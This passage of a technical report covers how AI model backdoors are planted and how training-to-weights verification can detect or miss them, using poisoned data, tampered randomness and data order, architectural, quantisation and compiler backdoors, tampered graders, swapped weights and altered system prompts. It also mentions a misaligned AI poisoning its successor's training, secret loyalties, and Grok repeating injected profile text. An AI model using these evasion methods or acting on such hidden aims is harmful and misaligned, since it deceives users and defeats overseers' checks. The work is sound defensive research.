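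As a compromise, the developer could go back to a checkpoint that had seen only 50 of the poisoned documents. This would keep about a fifth of the run. Souly and colleagues found that even 100 poisoned documents did not plant a working backdoor. If all the poison arrived in a fine-tuning dataset at the end, the developer would only need to repeat the fine-tuning.

Retraining also fails if the developer misses too many poisoned documents. If there are 500 and the developer removes half, the remaining 250 would be enough to produce the same backdoor.

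Training the model out of the misbehaviour takes much less computation. Souly and colleagues did this with examples of German questions answered in English. With at least 100 such examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of switching to German after the trigger fell below 30%, and a similar method brought the Pythia model's rate close to zero. But Souly and colleagues knew what the backdoor did. Hu and colleagues used clean training that was not aimed at any particular backdoor, and their backdoor survived.

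A retrained model can also have a new certificate, which lets outsiders check that the developer left out the documents in question. With a certified seed, the retrained model starts from different weights and trains on the data in a different order. It is in effect a new model, so it needs safety testing again.

### Insiders

The records may also discourage employees from poisoning a model. Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely to try. Most of the data for later training is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully than web data. An insider may also be able to see how the filters work.

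If every document has to be declared, an insider can no longer rely on undeclared data and has to put the poison in the official dataset, where a log can show who added it and who approved it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring more than one person's approval for any change. These measures strongly deter an employee who could lose a career or go to prison, but they do much less to deter someone who posts poisoned text anonymously on the web. Even for employees, the legal threat is uncertain, because Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested whether the main US computer crime law covers employees who use their normal access to subvert a model.

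Internal controls are weakest against senior executives, who can often override them and may influence any investigation. A certificate that outsiders can check is better protection, because an executive has no authority over the verifier. But if an executive had poison added to the declared data, the certificate helps expose them only if an independent party can also examine that data.

Banerjee and Aarne also worry that a misaligned AI system (one with goals its developers did not intend) could tamper with the training of its successor. Fear of prison would not deter it, but it would still have to get its poisoned data into the declared dataset. Forethought thinks companies will probably track all their training data by the time AI is capable enough for poisoning to be catastrophic, partly because AI could do much of the engineering work. Forethought does not think audits of finished models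 will be enough without such tracking. It proposes experiments in which one team plants poison in fully tracked data and another tries to find it.

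## Attack routes through code, randomness and training signals

Besides the training data, a model's weights depend on inputs that include the order of the data, the random numbers, the training code and the initial weights. In reinforcement learning, they also depend on a score for each of the model's answers. An attacker can tamper with one of these other inputs without changing any document in the dataset, so the dataset's hash will still match.

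Replays and zero-knowledge proofs give stronger evidence than a hash but may also miss the tampering. A replay reuses the declared code, settings and random numbers, so if the attacker has changed any of those, the replay repeats the change and produces exactly the published weights. A zero-knowledge proof has the same limitation, because it shows only that the declared procedure produced the weights.

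### Random numbers

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that for certain simple models, control over the random numbers is enough to plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect. Their main example is a classifier with one hidden layer, built with a method called Random Fourier Features:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos( 2π( gᵢ · x + bᵢ ) ) )

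Here x is the input, a list of numbers such as the entries on a loan application. Each gᵢ is a list of random weights, and each bᵢ is a random offset. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ, so the gᵢ keep their random values.

An honest trainer draws the gᵢ from a normal distribution, whereas a dishonest trainer uses a slightly different distribution, tied to a secret key k, so that gᵢ · k is nearly always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Suppose gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, which gives cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81. If gᵢ · k is 3.5, the new value is cos(2π × 3.6) = −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the classifier reverses its decision, for example approving a loan it would have rejected.

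An inspector could tell the tampered weights from honest ones only by solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible. This is true even if the inspector has the training data, the finished weights and all the random numbers. The trainer therefore has to show how the random numbers were generated, as well as record them.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Training changes all the weights in most neural networks, and nobody knows whether this backdoor could survive that. The attacker must also be able to add the key to the input, which is easier with a list of numbers than with text. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the key can work out the key by subtraction.

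In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor with ordinary Python libraries. In a classifier with 64 inputs, the key reversed 87% of decisions at first and over 99% after they changed one setting. Six statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored model and a clean one.

These results are weaker than they look. A random offset also reversed about half of the decisions, so a change of this size disrupts the classifier even without the key, and the key only makes the outcome predictable. Collins and colleagues compared two clean models to check that their tests were sensitive enough, and again found no difference. This suggests that the tests rarely give false alarms, but not that they would detect a backdoor. Collins and colleagues also did not establish that the lattice problem is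 hard for models this small.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it generated them properly, or several servers can generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

### The order of the data

Training normally assumes that examples arrive in random order. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed what an attacker can do by choosing the order. For N batches, a learning rate η and starting weights θ₁, the final weights are approximately

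θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ ∇²Lⱼ ∇Lₖ, where k runs over the batches before j

Here ∇Lⱼ is the gradient of the loss on batch j at the starting weights, and ∇²Lⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same for any batch order. The second includes each pair of batches only in the order training used them, so reordering the batches changes the result.

Reordering whole batches reduced an image classifier's accuracy from its usual 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Moving images between batches reduced it to roughly the level of random guessing. Reordering whole batches had almost no effect on a classifier of news articles.

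Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only genuine images. The attacker picks images whose combined gradient resembles the gradient of a poisoned batch, so the model learns to respond to a trigger that appears in none of them. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to images with a trigger covering 30% of the picture. Random guessing would give that answer about 10% of the time.

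| Images per batch | Genuine images, attacker can see the model | Genuine images, attacker cannot see the model | Ordinary poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 91% | 56% | 99.7% |
| 64 | 77% | 49% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 69% | 68% | 99.7% |

The results with genuine images varied widely depending on the answer the attacker chose. Another trigger of the same size, made of nine white lines, worked at most 34% of the time.

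In the backdoor attack, some images appear repeatedly and others may not appear at all. The dataset's hash would still match, but a verifier who counted how often the model saw each image would notice. Pure reordering doesn't change these counts. Both attacks would pass a replay that accepts the recorded order.

It is unclear how well this would work on a large language model. Shumailov and colleagues expect larger datasets to help the attacker because they offer more examples to choose from. But language models are trained with very large batches, and genuine examples that imitate a poisoned batch are harder to find as the batch grows.

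The trainer may also be the victim, because an attacker could tamper with the operating system, the disks or the storage software that delivers the data. Shumailov and colleagues therefore want developers to show the source of the randomness used to select batches.

### How far a certified seed helps

Choi and colleagues' certified seed addresses both problems by using a public rule to fix the starting weights and the data order. But the trainer still picks a 32-bit number that goes into the seed, so they can try about 4.3 billion seeds and keep the one they like best. How much this helps them depends on how unlikely the desired outcome is.

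It does not help with the random-number backdoor. In the first version of Collins and colleagues' main model, an ordinary random gᵢ has the required relationship to a given key about 20% of the time. The model has 1,200 of them, so the chance that all of them have it is

0.198¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁸⁴⁴

and 4.3 billion attempts make no practical difference.

The trainer has slightly more influence over the order. In a run with 80,957 steps, like Open-1B's, a given document has a 1 in 80,957 chance of landing in a given step. By trying every seed, the trainer could almost certainly put one document in a chosen step. They would have about an even chance of putting two documents in chosen steps, but only about a 1 in 120,000 chance with three. Shumailov and colleagues' backdoor requires control over whole batches.

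However, the trainer can easily get around the 32-bit limit. The seed also depends on the data, so adding a space to one document gives them another 4.3 billion seeds to try. With enough computing power, they could place three or four documents, but not a whole batch. To select for how the finished model behaves, they would need a full training run for each attempt.

A better rule would make the trainer commit to the dataset, then add a random number that an outside party publishes after the commitment. The verifier would also have to track abandoned commitments, because a trainer who disliked the result could alter a document and start again.

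Choi and colleagues' scheme also lets the trainer choose the declared settings that determine how the random numbers become starting weights, and use a curriculum, which influences when the model sees different kinds of data. Both have legitimate uses, but someone has to check them. The memorisation test cannot check the data order within a segment, but a verifier can, by replaying the segment with the order computed from the seed. The seed should also determine every other random choice in the run.

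### Architecture and training code

A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and the way they connect. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) hid a backdoor in the architecture by adding a path from the input image directly to a late layer. This path performs fixed calculations with no trainable weights. It adds almost nothing to the late layer unless the image contains a small checkerboard, in which case it adds large values.

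The altered classifier was 80.2% accurate on normal images, compared with 81.4% for an unaltered one, but only 10% accurate when the checkerboard was present. Bober-Irizar and colleagues then trained the same architecture from scratch on a different dataset. This removed backdoors that other methods had stored in the weights, but the architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to random chance. A certificate stating that this model started from random weights and trained only on clean data could be true.

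That backdoor made the model fail, but the attacker could not choose which wrong answer it gave. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible backdoor for models that handle both images and text. When a trigger word appears, the altered architecture adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal values. This pushes the output towards the attacker's goal, such as promoting a brand or producing harmful images.

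The model file stores these numbers alongside the weights, and the code tests for the trigger. A link that accounted for every number in the file would show that training did not produce these. A dishonest trainer could still declare them as harmless constants, so someone would have to read the code that uses them.

Testing a model can miss a backdoor that reading its code could reveal. In another construction, Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature-checking component to an ordinary model. The altered model misbehaves only when the input contains a valid digital signature. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which it behaves differently from the original. However, the component is not hidden, so someone who reads the model's description could find it.

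Training code can also poison a model whose architecture is sound. For example, the data loader could add a trigger to some examples before they reach the model. The files on disk would stay clean, and a replay with the same program would reproduce the poisoned weights. The verifier should therefore replay with independently reviewed code, or with a program written from the published description of the training.

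The link should include a hash of the architecture and all the training code, so that reviewers know which code to read. A model's definition is tiny compared with its training data, so people can read the whole definition. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that a backdoor like theirs needs a path from the raw input to the output, so reviewers can look for such a path.

Briglia and colleagues expect backdoors to be especially hard to find in models made of several connected parts. They propose an audit that examines both the code and the model's internal values as it runs. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), no mainstream benchmark has detailed labels for this kind of backdoor, so researchers have no standard way to measure how well such audits work.

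### Starting weights

A valid record of fine-tuning does not rule out a backdoor inherited from the base model, because fine-tuning removes only some backdoors. Bober-Irizar and colleagues took backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian signs. A backdoor made by directly editing the weights disappeared after one pass through the data, and a backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly. A backdoor built into the network's architecture remained. Hu and colleagues' backdoor in a language model also survived a long period of training on clean data.

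Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can make a backdoor in any network permanent by rebuilding the network with one extra layer. The outputs stay the same, but gradient descent never changes the weights. A customer would soon notice a model that could not be fine-tuned at all, so an attacker might protect only the part that contains the backdoor. Most versions of the signature-checking component already resist changes from gradient descent.

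The link therefore has to extend back through every earlier model to a certified random start. If one certificate is missing, the evidence covers only the training after that gap.

Some models combine components from different sources. For example, a developer may take the text encoder, which turns text into numbers, from one company and the rest of the model from another. Briglia and colleagues warn that many services can share one compromised component, so each component needs a record of its own history.

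### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. It attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program, such as one that runs tests on code the model wrote, or a reward model, another AI model trained to score answers.

In 2026, developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, write software, work as agents and refuse harmful requests. A link between training data and weights that covered only the earlier training on text would not verify the reinforcement learning that shapes much of this behaviour.

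Leaving out the optimiser's running averages, one update has three parts:

answer: yᵢ = sample(θᵢ, xᵢ, s)

score: rᵢ = R(xᵢ, yᵢ)

new weights: θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ, rᵢ)

where xᵢ is the task, s is a random seed, and R is the grader. The trainer can commit to the tasks beforehand but not to the answers, because each answer depends on weights that do not exist yet. This is why the certified seed does not cover reinforcement learning.

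An attacker can poison a model by changing the scores used to train it. Suppose a normal grader gives secure code 0.9 and flawed code 0.2, but a tampered grader reverses them whenever the task mentions a certain company. The model then learns to write flawed code for that company. The tasks look harmless and the model wrote all the answers itself, so an accurate record of both would pass verification. Replaying the training would also miss the attack if the replay reused the recorded scores.

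Outsiders may also be able to influence the scores. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who get a chatbot to give undesirable answers and then click "thumbs up". If the developer trains on user ratings, this could gradually change the model's behaviour without anyone breaking into the company.

To cover reinforcement learning, the trainer would have to commit in advance to the tasks, the grader and a rule for choosing the random seeds. Without a fixed seed, a trainer could keep generating answers until one suited them. The trainer would then record each answer and its score as they appeared. For a sample of updates, the verifier would regenerate the answers, score them again and repeat the update.

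Regenerating the answers exactly is difficult for the same reasons as exact replay. If the model used a website or another tool, the record must include what the tool returned, because the tool may later respond differently. Somebody also has to check these responses for poison.

If the verifier may see the grader, they can rerun it. For developers who want to keep a reward model secret, *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes issuing each score with a zero-knowledge proof that a reward model with the committed weights produced it. This would prevent a trainer from secretly switching to a different reward model or inventing scores.

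Liao and colleagues tested reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check. At that speed, proving a million scores on one machine would take 1.6 to 6.5 years. The work could be split among many machines, but Liao and colleagues recommend the method for audits that can wait. Proving only a random sample of scores would be faster but could miss a small number of false ones.

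The proofs cover a version of the reward model with simplified arithmetic, which ranked pairs of answers the same way as the original 93.5% to 99% of the time. The trainer would therefore have to use the simplified version's scores in training, or the proofs would not match the scores used.

Another gap is that the proof begins only after other software has turned the text into numbers. Someone still has to check that these numbers came from the answer in question.

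Liao and colleagues do not claim to show that the reward model is well trained or unbiased. A reward model that had learned to give flawed code high scores would still produce valid proofs for all its scores. The reward model's own weights therefore also need to be verifiably linked to its training data, and somebody has to inspect the human judgements it learned from.

### Filters and preprocessing

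An attacker who cannot get poisoned text past a filter may try to weaken the filter. Even a slight loss of accuracy helps, because a filter that catches 99% of the poison instead of 99.9% lets through ten times as much.

Banerjee and Aarne describe two ways to attack the filter that screens training data. The attacker can replace the filter with a worse one, or interfere with its development, for example by poisoning the data the filter was trained on. If the developer's record begins with the finished dataset, it will pass verification in either case.

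*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* notes that current systems do not make data extraction and processing fully verifiable. With a full record of the processing steps, an auditor could rerun them and detect a filter that had been secretly replaced, but not one that was already weak when the developer declared it. A filter that is itself an AI model also needs a record of its own training.

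Banerjee and Aarne propose that changes to a filter require the same approvals and tamper-proof logs as changes to the data. They also suggest having different teams build different stages, so that no insider understands the whole system. Finally, they suggest planting known malicious samples, called canaries, to see whether the filter catches them.

They acknowledge that splitting up the teams reduces productivity and may make the filters worse. It also concentrates power in the few people who know how everything fits together.

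Canaries can reveal a small drop in a filter's accuracy if there are enough of them. Out of 1,000 canaries, a filter that catches 99.9% of poison would miss about one, while a filter that catches 99% would miss about ten. If the developer raises an alarm at five misses, the better filter would set it off by chance less than 1% of the time, and the worse one about 97% of the time. With only 100 canaries, the worse filter would miss one on average.

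However, canaries test the filter only against the kinds of poison the developer has thought of. An attacker could make the filter ignore one pattern and otherwise work as before, so it would still catch every canary. Reviewers would have to examine the filter's code or its training data to find that exception.

### The verifier as a target

Once people rely on a verifier, an attacker may find it easier to corrupt the verifier than to deceive it. They could alter the checking program so that it accepts everything, add their own key to the list of trusted keys, or replace the hash of a good model with that of a poisoned one.

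Attackers can also target programs that sign records. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* gives the example of photo-editing software that signs each edited image. Someone who compromised the software could put a valid signature on any image. A data-processing program that signs its own output has the same weakness.

A valid proof can also mislead if the verifier does not check what it refers to. Liao and colleagues took an ordinary proof that a model had produced a certain score and made six kinds of changes to the accompanying details. The proof remained valid every time because it covered only the calculation. Their system ties each proof to a specific request, model, configuration and version of the checking software, and rejected all the altered records they tested.

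If a proof system needs a secret one-time setup, several parties can run it together so that no single party learns the secret, which would let that party forge proofs.

A verifier may also hold information worth stealing. Under Choi and colleagues' protocol, the verifier sees the training data, code and weights. A thief who also obtained the filtering code could use it to design poison that passes the filter. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to outside networks. The developer would first give the verifier only hashes, then bring the full data and weights to the cluster.

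The best protection is to use more than one verifier. If the evidence is public, several organisations can check it with programs they wrote separately, and an attacker would have to corrupt every check to keep the results from disagreeing. This is practical for signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, which take little computation to check.

Replay is harder to spread among many verifiers, because each needs hardware that can reproduce the training. If the developer used expensive or proprietary chips, outsiders may not be able to get them. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could then rerun a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints closer together, and repeat this until the pieces between checkpoints are small enough for the verifier to check. The verifier still needs to run those pieces on hardware that the developer does not control.

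## Attack routes after training: model files, prompts and serving

A certificate for a training run identifies the finished weights by their hash, but users rarely interact with those weights unaltered and with nothing added. Somebody usually shrinks the weights to save memory, compiles the model for particular chips, and perhaps adds an adapter. The company that runs the model then adds its own instructions to the start of every conversation. Some of these steps change the weights, so they no longer match the certificate, while others change the model's answers without affecting the match.

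| Step after training | Does the certified hash still match? | What can change the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | No | The rounding of the weights |
| Compilation | It may | The order and precision of the calculations |
| Adapter | Yes, for the base model | Extra weights in a separate file |
| Merge | No | Weights from another model |
| Swap | No, but somebody has to check | Any of the weights |
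| System prompt | Yes | The company's instructions |
| Retrieved documents and tools | Yes | Text the model reads while answering |

### Quantisation

Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantisation replaces these with shorter numbers, typically 8 or 4 bits long. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 3.5 at 4 bits. If the shorter format allowed only whole numbers, weights of 2.1 and 2.4 would both become 2.

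The rounded model can therefore behave differently from the original, and an attacker who controls the training can exploit this. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) prepared three language models that behaved normally until someone converted them to GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers. The converted versions differed from the originals by 88.7 percentage points in writing insecure code, 85.0 in inserting chosen content into answers, and 30.1 in refusing harmless requests. The attack worked on nine variants of the format, and one model could target all of them. Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 models in these variants at the time.

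In this attack, the person who converts the model is honest. They can sign the converted file, and anyone who repeats the conversion will get the same misbehaving model. A data-to-weights link helps at an earlier stage, because the attack needs unusual training that keeps most weights within narrow ranges. A complete training record would include the code that does this, and a reviewer would have good reason to question it.

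A user who has no such record can try to disrupt the backdoor before converting the model. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, measure how far quantisation (Q) moves the weights W, then push the original weights a little in the opposite direction:

δ = Q(W) − W

W′ = W − αδ

Suppose α is 0.5. A weight of 2.4 normally rounds to 2, so δ is −0.4 and the corrected weight is 2.6, which rounds to 3. A weight of 2.1 becomes 2.15 and still rounds to 2. The correction therefore changes the rounding only for weights fairly close to a boundary. In tests on image classifiers, the correction reduced the attack's success to nearly zero and kept accuracy high. It also suppressed the three kinds of misbehaviour that Egashira and colleagues planted in language models.

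The choice of α is a weak point. The written procedure picks the value that minimizes the attack's success rate while preserving accuracy, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't measure that rate. The corrected weights also have a new hash, so the record has to include the correction as another step.

Yang and colleagues exclude attacks on the conversion software itself. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one. The tampered software plants a backdoor by choosing which way to round certain weights, for example turning 2.4 into 3. The original model can be clean and have a valid certificate for every training step.

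### Signing and repeating the conversion

Sharif's draft standard treats quantisation as a separate step with its own signed record. The record holds the hashes of the original and converted weights, the name of the method, a hash of the conversion software, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Sharif suggests rejecting models with unusually large errors.

This test would miss Egashira and colleagues' attack, in which the software rounds correctly. It might catch the tampered software, because ordinary rounding is never off by more than half a step, and rounding 2.4 to 3 is off by 0.6. But some legitimate methods also round a weight to the farther value when this improves the model as a whole, so the test can't always enforce the half-step limit.

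Repeating the conversion with a trusted copy of the software and comparing hashes is a much more precise test. It takes far less computation than training, and simple rounding involves no long sums, so hardware noise hardly affects the result. Some methods tune the rounding on a sample of text, which the record must then include.

An auditor also needs to test both the original model and the converted one, because some backdoors appear only after quantisation, and tests of the converted model may miss ordinary ones. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tried five backdoor defences on image classifiers with an ordinary backdoor. After 8-bit quantisation, none of the defences detected the backdoor, although it still worked more than 99% of the time. At 4 bits, one defence worked on one of the two datasets but failed on the other.

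### Compilation

A compiler turns a model into a program tuned for particular chips. This can change the rounding slightly, much as using different GPUs does during training. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes a backdoor that depends on these differences and makes the model misbehave only after compilation.

A hash of the weights is little help here, because the weights may match the certificate exactly. The record should therefore include the compiler's version, its settings and a hash of the compiled program, and the final safety tests should run on that program.

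### Adapters and merged models

An adapter is a separate file of extra weights, usually made with LoRA. The base model can match its certificate while the adapter adds a backdoor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people download and use adapters immediately, with no institution reviewing them.

Inspecting the adapter's weights gives mixed results. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) proposes looking for changes concentrated in a few directions, on the theory that a backdoor uses a narrow channel. This method suits websites that screen many adapters, because it works without running them or knowing the trigger. But the survey describes a backdooring method that a different weight-based detector, PEFTGuard, never caught in tests on six public adapters.

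*LoRA-Patch* (2026) tries to repair a suspicious adapter instead of rejecting it. It compares the model with and without the adapter, layer by layer, and steers the adapted model back towards the original. This works only if the base model is trustworthy, which a certificate could support.

Adapters are also the easiest weights to certify, because exact replay and zero-knowledge proofs both already work for LoRA updates to models with billions of weights. An organisation could reasonably refuse any adapter that lacks its own verifiable link to its training data long before it could demand such a link for every base model.

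Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of a base model. If W₀ is the base model and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes made by two rounds of fine-tuning, a simple merge is

W = W₀ + a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂

where a₁ and a₂ set how much of each change to include. Anyone with the three models can repeat this sum and compare hashes. As with any model built from others, each of the three also needs its own certificate.

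### Swapped weights

An attacker with access to a company's servers can replace the certified model with a different one. The training record will still look correct, because the attacker trained the replacement elsewhere. The company could also make the swap itself, and Sharif lists quietly replacing a good model with a cheaper one as a threat.

A user who downloads a model can hash the file and check the result against the certificate, but a user of a hosted chatbot sees only the answers and has to rely on the company to do this check. The company should do it every time a server loads the weights, using a reference hash that the people who run the servers can't alter. Even then, someone who controls a server could hash the right file and load a different one.

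Attested serving makes this harder. A chip in the server signs a statement of which program and weights the server loaded, and the user's software checks the signature before sending a question. The encrypted connection also has to end inside the attested machine, or the company could present an attestation from one machine and answer from another. As with attested training, the evidence is weaker when the suspect owns the hardware.

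In Sharif's draft, the server also signs every answer together with the hash of the weights. This helps detect changes made to the answer on its way to the user. But like the draft's other signatures, it shows who made a claim without establishing that the claim is true.

### Grok's system prompt

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company adds before the user's first message. Changing it can be as bad for users as model poisoning, though it isn't strictly poisoning because the weights stay the same.

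In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its policies and that the person had bypassed its review process. It did not identify the person or explain how they had done it.

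A perfect certificate for Grok's weights would have been valid before, during and after the incident.

Users had found an earlier change of this kind in February 2025, an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

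Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to software separate from the model restored a set of old instructions on the evening of 7 July, and they stayed live for 16 hours. In a passage quoted by NDTV, xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

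The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the instructions xAI blamed appeared nowhere in the published history of Grok's prompts. He recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would prevent accidental omissions, but readers would still have no proof that Grok was using the published text. The public copy would also lack any instructions that other software adds later, unless xAI published the complete text that reaches the model.

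Few companies publish even this much. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November 2025 that xAI was still releasing its prompts regularly and that Anthropic published those for its website and phone apps. It found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The EU's code of practice asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in their report on each model.

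In Sharif's chain of signed records, the record of a deployed model also has no entry for the system prompt, although it includes the weights and the hardware. Each signed answer can include a hash of the "input prompt", but the draft does not specify whether this covers the system prompt or only the user's message.

### Approving a release

The person responsible for the May change got around xAI's review, so a written rule that somebody must approve each change is not enough. The servers themselves should load a release only if it has valid signatures from at least two people. Those signatures need to cover the whole release: the weights, the compiled program, any adapters, the system prompt, the list of tools, and the software that assembles the final prompt.

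This would have blocked the May change unless a second person had agreed to it. It might not have stopped the July update, because reviewers could have approved the software without realising that it would restore old instructions. They would have had a better chance of noticing if they had seen the complete text sent to the model before and after the update.

Requiring two signatures slows down urgent fixes. A sensible exception would let one person restore a previously approved release, since this introduces nothing new. As with training data, only outside checks give much protection against senior executives.

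Tan and colleagues also recommend giving a running model few permissions, restricting its access to files and the network, and keeping central logs. These measures reduce the damage from a bad model even when every signature is valid.

### Retrieved documents and tools

Many chatbots search the web, read files or use other programs while answering. The text they find can influence the answer as strongly as the system prompt does, and no certificate can list it in advance, because it may not exist yet.

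In August 2026, Grok posted false accusations against Musk and calls for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that users had put the statements in their own profiles and asked Grok to repeat the profiles. Grok called this a prompt-injection glitch, meaning that it had treated text it was given to read as instructions. But a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence, and xAI had issued no formal statement. Grok may instead have repeated the text because users asked it to. Either way, the words came from the profiles, not from a change to the weights.

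Retrieved text can also trigger a backdoor that is already in the weights. Forethought describes an insider who puts a secret password into a company's code or a system prompt. Copies of the model that read it start to misbehave and pass the password on to other copies.

The practical record is a log of every search the model made and everything it retrieved, with hashes and times. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that a deployed frontier model systematically looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The log would show such behaviour whether it came from the training data, the prompt or something else.

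### Lightweight proofs of inference

A user could avoid relying on the company's servers if each answer came with a proof that the certified model had produced it. Full zero-knowledge proofs of inference (running a model to get an answer) exist but are very slow. In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues proposed a faster check in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*.

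The server saves all the intermediate values from its calculation, puts their hashes into a Merkle tree and sends the root to the user. The user's software picks one number in the output at random and asks for the values and weights that produced it. It checks that calculation, then picks one of those values at random and checks it the same way, continuing back to the input. If the server used a different model, its values should not fit the certified weights.

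Anchuri and colleagues compared this with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights:

| | zkLLM | Lightweight check |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time for the server | 388.3 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 183 kilobytes | about 3.4 megabytes |
| Time to check | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |

The server's extra work is about 67,000 times faster, and the proof is about 19 times larger. The test used tables with 64 rows, apparently one for each token. If the time grows in proportion to text length, 2,000 tokens would take about 0.2 seconds, which is still practical.

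This speed comes with a weaker guarantee. The check is meant to detect a model that behaves substantially differently from the certified one. In one test, it distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat version, whose weights differ throughout. In another, an attacker tried to invent intermediate values that would fit the certified weights, and failed in all of about 3.5 million checks. But Anchuri and colleagues did not test a small edit like PoisonGPT's. As with a benchmark, such an edit might show up only when someone asks about the altered fact.

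Each proof also reveals about 1.7 megabytes of the model's weights, so fewer than 10,000 proofs would contain as much data as the whole model at 16 bits per weight. A company that keeps its weights secret would have to limit the number of checks or let only a trusted auditor run them.

The server can send the root with each answer and the rest of the proof only when a user asks, as long as it can't predict which answers users will check. If a company uses the wrong model for 1% of its answers, and every check of a wrong-model answer detects the switch, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching it. If the company uses the wrong model for only one customer, other customers' checks will all pass, so that customer has to make some checks too.

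The last step compares the server's starting values with the actual input, so the user's software needs the complete text that went into the model, including the system prompt. If xAI had offered such proofs in May 2025, an unpublished instruction in Grok's prompt would have made them fail. For the same reason, the method can't give ordinary users much assurance about a chatbot whose system prompt is secret.

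### Which route to close first

Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data above every other route, though swapped models also worry them. Forethought argues that, where a company can't reliably prevent swaps, replacing the model "could be much easier" than a sophisticated data-poisoning attack. It groups the defences into three plans:

| Defence | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
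| Audits of the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable protection against swapped weights or prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tamper-proof tracking of all training data | Yes | No | No |

Forethought suspects that leading AI companies are currently at Plan C, but it would devote only about 5% of additional machine-learning research to that situation, compared with 55% to Plan B and 40% to Plan A. Preventing swaps is important, but it is a matter of ordinary computer security, so research on training and auditing models can't do much to help.

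Plan C is weak even if the audits are good, because an attacker can swap in a model that nobody has audited. The audits may also miss a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden aim of serving a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open models and that these evade tests of the model's behaviour, although Forethought judged in January 2026 that such tests could probably catch a secret loyalty.

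The two rankings disagree less than they seem to, because they are based on different attackers. Someone outside the company can put poisoned text on the web without breaking into anything, but swapping a model requires access to the company's servers. Banerjee and Aarne also assume that someone will compare the hashes, while Forethought doubts that companies do this reliably.

For a hosted model, protection against swaps should come first. It takes far less work than verifying a training run, and without it the certificate may describe a model nobody is using. A company that built a complete data-to-weights link but left its servers open to swaps would have done the hardest part of Plan A without meeting the requirements of Plan B. For a downloadable model, each user can compare the hash, so poisoned data is the bigger remaining problem.

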